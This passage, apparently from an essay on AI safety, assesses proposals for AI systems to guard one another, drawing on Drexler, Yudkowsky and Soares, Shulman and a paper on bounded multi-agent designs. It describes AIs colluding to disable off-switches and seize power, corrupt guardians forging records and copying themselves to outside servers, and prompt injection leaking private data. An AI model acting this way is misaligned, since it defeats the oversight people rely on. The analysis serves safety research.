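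Another participant answered that redundancy works best against random, independent faults, but an AI with harmful goals, like any attacker, would look for the cases that every guardian misses. Wentworth also expects detectors to fail together when an AI begins to reason in an unfamiliar way, because the change would affect all of them.

Separate training may not be enough to prevent this. Today's models share many errors even when different companies build them, and AIs with very different final goals could still share some intermediate ones. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to earn money would both do better if nobody could switch them off, so neither would have much reason to report the other for disabling the off switch.

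*Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* argues, more hopefully, that if each AI has some chance of turning out well by default, developers could create many different ones at the same time. The good ones would work in the same direction, while the others pursued conflicting goals.

Suppose each of ten AIs independently has a 20% chance of turning out well. The chance that at least one is good is 89%, but the chance that at least six are good, a majority, is only 0.6%. The plan therefore depends on the bad AIs not working together. If the AIs share a training method that makes them turn out badly, their chances are not independent, and building ten may give no more protection than building one.

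### Whether guardians would collude

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler argues that people can use untrustworthy AIs safely by making it hard for them to collude. He adapts the argument from his earlier report on superintelligence, and applies it to AIs that answer questions, the older meaning of "oracle" in AI safety. He lists conditions that affect collusion:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
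|---|---|
| Few AIs have to take part | Many AIs have to take part |
| The plot works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plot |
| The AIs have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Any AI can communicate with any other | Information passes through a few limited channels |
| The AIs make repeated decisions and observe one another's actions | Each decision stands alone and the AIs observe little |
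| All the AIs know these circumstances | They lack this knowledge |

Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to choose the conditions on the right anyway. Competing AIs produce better proposals, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A model that stays fixed while it answers a series of questions has no memory of earlier interactions, so it cannot build trust with a partner.

In his wider design, AIs compete to propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from other competing AIs. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while others check budgets, deadlines and legal compliance and report to people.

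These conditions support the mutual-guardian proposal less than they seem to. There would be only a handful of permanent guardians, and a majority of them would be enough for a successful plot. They would also have to observe one another's actions over a long period to do their job. Training them differently would help make their goals differ, but on most of the other points the proposal falls on the left side of the table. Drexler's argument better supports putting short, separate questions to many AIs.

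Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea of having powerful AIs guard one another in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AIs to collude once the AIs are smart enough to matter. They imagine a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children, who use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

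A simple inequality shows where they differ from Drexler. Let R be the reward for reporting a plot, V an AI's share if the plot succeeds, and q the chance of success. Ignoring any punishment for a failed plot, reporting is the better choice when

R > qV.

Drexler's conditions lower q. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise V, which could be enormous if the prize is control over the future. If V is 1,000 times R, reporting is better only if q is below 0.1%. Suppose an AI that is considering a plot needs ten others to stay silent. If each independently has a 50% chance of doing so, q is just under 0.1%, and reporting is better. If the plot needs only two others, reporting is better only if each has at most about a 3% chance of staying silent. Large groups in which one refusal is enough to stop a plot are therefore much safer, as Drexler says, but only if the AIs' choices are independent.

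Yudkowsky and Soares add that the temptation would be greatest when people are close to using the AIs to build a trustworthy superintelligence, because misaligned AIs would then be about to lose their last chance to gain power. Even without secret messages, guardians might coordinate through prices, changes to shared systems, or people's predictable reactions.

They also object that adding AIs mostly makes the point of failure harder to see. The monitors have to be clever enough to recognise every trick, but not capable enough to carry out a betrayal themselves. People also need a plan for what to do once a monitor catches an AI cheating. These are real gaps in the mutual-guardian proposal. The objection is weaker against Drexler's design, which limits what each AI knows and whom it can reach. The analogy of the city does not directly address those limits. However, Drexler does not show that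 they would hold against AIs much more capable than the people who set them.

### Whether one guardian can overpower the rest

Suppose guardians A, B and C have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and the stronger side wins any conflict. Any two guardians can then defeat the third. But if A and B eliminate C, A can eliminate B next, so B should refuse to join A. C should refuse to join either A or B for the same reason. No alliance forms, so all three guardians survive.

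This balance is easy to upset. If A's strength grows by 10% a month while the others' strength stays the same, A can defeat both of them after four months. Equal strength is not safe either. If all three have a strength of 4, A and B can eliminate C, and neither can eliminate the other afterwards. The proposal requires the guardians to be equal, which removes a reason for them to distrust an ally.

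The balance also assumes that guardians cannot make binding promises. If A could prove to B that it would never attack, the two could safely eliminate C. An AI might prove this by letting B inspect its program or by changing its own goals, neither of which people can do.

#### What people might gain from rivalry

Even a stable balance only protects the guardians from one another. But Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, argued in a comment on *Godzilla Strategies* that rivalry can benefit weaker parties too. Customers do better when companies compete than under a monopoly. Politicians treat people better when they might lose an election, and small states get better treatment when several superpowers want their support.

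Shulman also thought the Godzilla comparison was misleading, because the number of powerful AIs need not change. The choice may be between two copies of one AI and two different AIs. If the AIs are different, people can use whatever they control to help the one that treats them better.

Wentworth replied that human support would soon have too little influence on the outcome, because once AIs reach human ability, they can copy themselves easily, learn quickly and coordinate well. Another reader noted that competition can also make the powerful exploit the weak more ruthlessly, and that the result depends on whether the weak can choose which of the powerful to deal with.

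In older comments, Shulman himself doubted that people would benefit from a society of AIs with different goals. The AIs could maximise their gains by forming the smallest coalition able to win, and people would probably not be in it. AIs that care about people might include them, but that would require a large share of the AIs to be safe already. He pointed to North Korea, where the regime could let citizens starve as long as it paid its soldiers and officials. He also thought that AIs might coordinate more easily than people because they can copy themselves, return to saved versions and modify how they think.

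Rivalry between AIs is therefore most useful to people while people control something the AIs need and cannot take. If two AIs need a data centre's electricity and only people can turn it on, people can bargain with both. People lose that advantage if the AIs can seize the power station, either alone or together.

### Three guardians accuse one another

Suppose an attacker corrupts one of three equally capable guardians. If both honest guardians recognise this, they outvote it two to one. But two corrupt guardians could frame an honest one and produce the same vote. People can rely on the majority only if they already know that at most one guardian is corrupt and that the honest ones are right.

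The attacker may be able to prevent a majority altogether. Suppose A accuses B, B accuses C, and C accuses A. Each guardian has made one accusation and received one, and any of the three could be the culprit:

| Corrupt guardian | Correct accusation | Honest guardian's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A | C accuses A | B accuses C |
| B | A accuses B | C accuses A |
| C | B accuses C | A accuses B |

If A is the culprit, it may have sent B a forged record of C copying itself to an outside server. B then accuses C in good faith, while C has caught A actually copying itself to such a server. The KelpDAO attacker likewise deceived an honest guardian with false data.

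The pattern of accusations fits all three explanations equally well. People with no other evidence have a one in three chance of picking the culprit. If they shut down an honest guardian, one corrupt and one honest guardian remain, with no third to break the tie.

#### What people would need to find the culprit

People would need records that no guardian can alter. If separate equipment logs every connection that leaves the data centre, and people can read the log without a guardian's help, they can check whether C contacted the outside server. Signed messages, which helped the Byzantine generals, would also help here if A sent B and C conflicting versions of a record, but not if A sent both the same false record.

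People also have to be able to check the accusation. An engineer can confirm that a server received a file at 14:05, but would find it much harder to confirm that a guardian's design for a new power station has a hidden weakness, especially if only the guardian could have produced the design. Competing critics like those Drexler proposes would help most if they could break such a claim into steps that an engineer can follow.

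People could also test the guardians. Suppose a test flags a corrupt guardian 90% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time. If they test all three and only C is flagged, the probability that C is the corrupt one rises from 33% to about 98%, provided the test's errors are independent. But a corrupt guardian might recognise the test and behave well. If the test then flags it only 10% of the time, as often as an honest one, the probability stays at 33%.

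Shulman told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with a podcast, that society may need to do a lot of work on verifying and testing claims that AI advice is honest, even once AIs can make great advances. He wanted the ability to check such claims, and its influence, to grow faster than AI disinformation and manipulation.

People must be able to pause all three guardians without asking any of them, and keep essential services running while they investigate. If an outsider corrupted the guardians, people could restore them from copies made before the attack, but a fault that came from training would be in the copies too. Wentworth's worry about recovery is most serious when the fault came from training, because people who relied on the guardians to find dangerous behaviour may have no other way to learn that the restored guardians are unsafe.

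### Guardians that cannot do much alone

A guardian can be useful without having much power. One reader replied to Wentworth by proposing an overseer that can only switch off the AI it monitors. If it misses a problem, people are no worse off than they would be without it, apart from its cost and any false confidence it gives them. Wentworth answered that he objects mainly to plans that rely on AI oversight as the primary protection. He argued that if people had tools good enough to make the overseer reliable, they could use those tools directly on the dangerous AI.

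A corrupt overseer of this kind, like a bus guardian that can only block messages, could still do serious damage if the AI it controls runs something essential, such as a hospital's systems. But the overseer could not spend money, rewrite orders or recruit other agents.

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts with deliberate limits. They call an agent bounded relative to a set of goals if limits on its information, design, resources or available actions stop it from achieving all those goals perfectly or without giving anything up. Such an agent may still be excellent at one task. A calculator, for example, is nearly perfect at arithmetic but cannot prove a theorem.

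Each powerful guardian could do great harm by itself, and people depend on the others to stop it, whereas a compromised specialist with bounded powers can do only what its limits allow. Hyland and colleagues would separate knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposals from approvals. They also expect narrow agents to be easier to verify, because an inspector can check which data an agent reads, which tools it uses and what it may output.

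One of their examples is a company assistant that can read private data, browse untrusted websites and send messages to outsiders. An instruction hidden on a website could make it send the private data to an attacker. If each permission is given to a different agent, the agent that reads the malicious page has no private data to send.

#### What would make the limits hold

Dividing permissions does little if the agents can freely combine them. Suppose an agent with a company's payment card details can send any text to a second agent that contacts sellers. Together, they can leak the card number. If the first agent can send only one of four fixed replies, each reply carries at most two bits of information. A 16-digit number can contain about 53 bits, so leaking it would take at least 27 replies. The company would have time to notice, and a limit on the number of replies could stop the leak.

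The limits also need protection from the agents. If a specialist can edit its own permissions or persuade an administrator to widen them, its limits last only as long as it behaves well. Some limits hold even if a specialist misbehaves, such as a payment agent's fixed spending cap or a bus coupler's lack of enough memory to replay a message.

Developers can easily withhold a password, but they don't yet understand well which restrictions on memory, computing power or training would remove a dangerous ability. Hyland and colleagues point out that most methods for making models smaller try to preserve their abilities. They also accept that planning, persuasion and technical knowledge can be both useful and dangerous. In those cases, they would also rely on monitoring, outside verification and human oversight.

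The orchestrator that assigns the specialists' work could become the kind of powerful AI that the design is meant to avoid. If it can see everything and use every tool, an attacker who compromises it controls the whole system. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving orchestrators narrow duties, having several check one another, publishing the rules for assigning tasks, and referring decisions that affect safety to people. Each orchestrator would need limits that the others could not remove, or one compromise could still spread.

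These precautions are expensive and reduce performance. Specialists have to communicate, check one another and sometimes repeat work, and they may do badly on tasks that need broad knowledge, such as open-ended research. A company under pressure from competitors might give one agent a few more permissions each month until that agent could run the system alone. The limits would therefore have to apply to each agent's combined permissions, and people would have to review the total whenever they added a permission.

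Bounded specialists may also be too weak to stop dangerous AIs that other people build, which was the original purpose of the powerful guardians. Drexler notes that a method for making AIs behave well would not be enough by itself, because careless or malicious developers might not use it. Many specialists working together might defend against a dangerous AI, but the published arguments do not establish this. Hyland and colleagues would allow more general agents for tasks that specialists cannot handle. If defence were one of those tasks, the general agent in charge of it would need guardians of its own.
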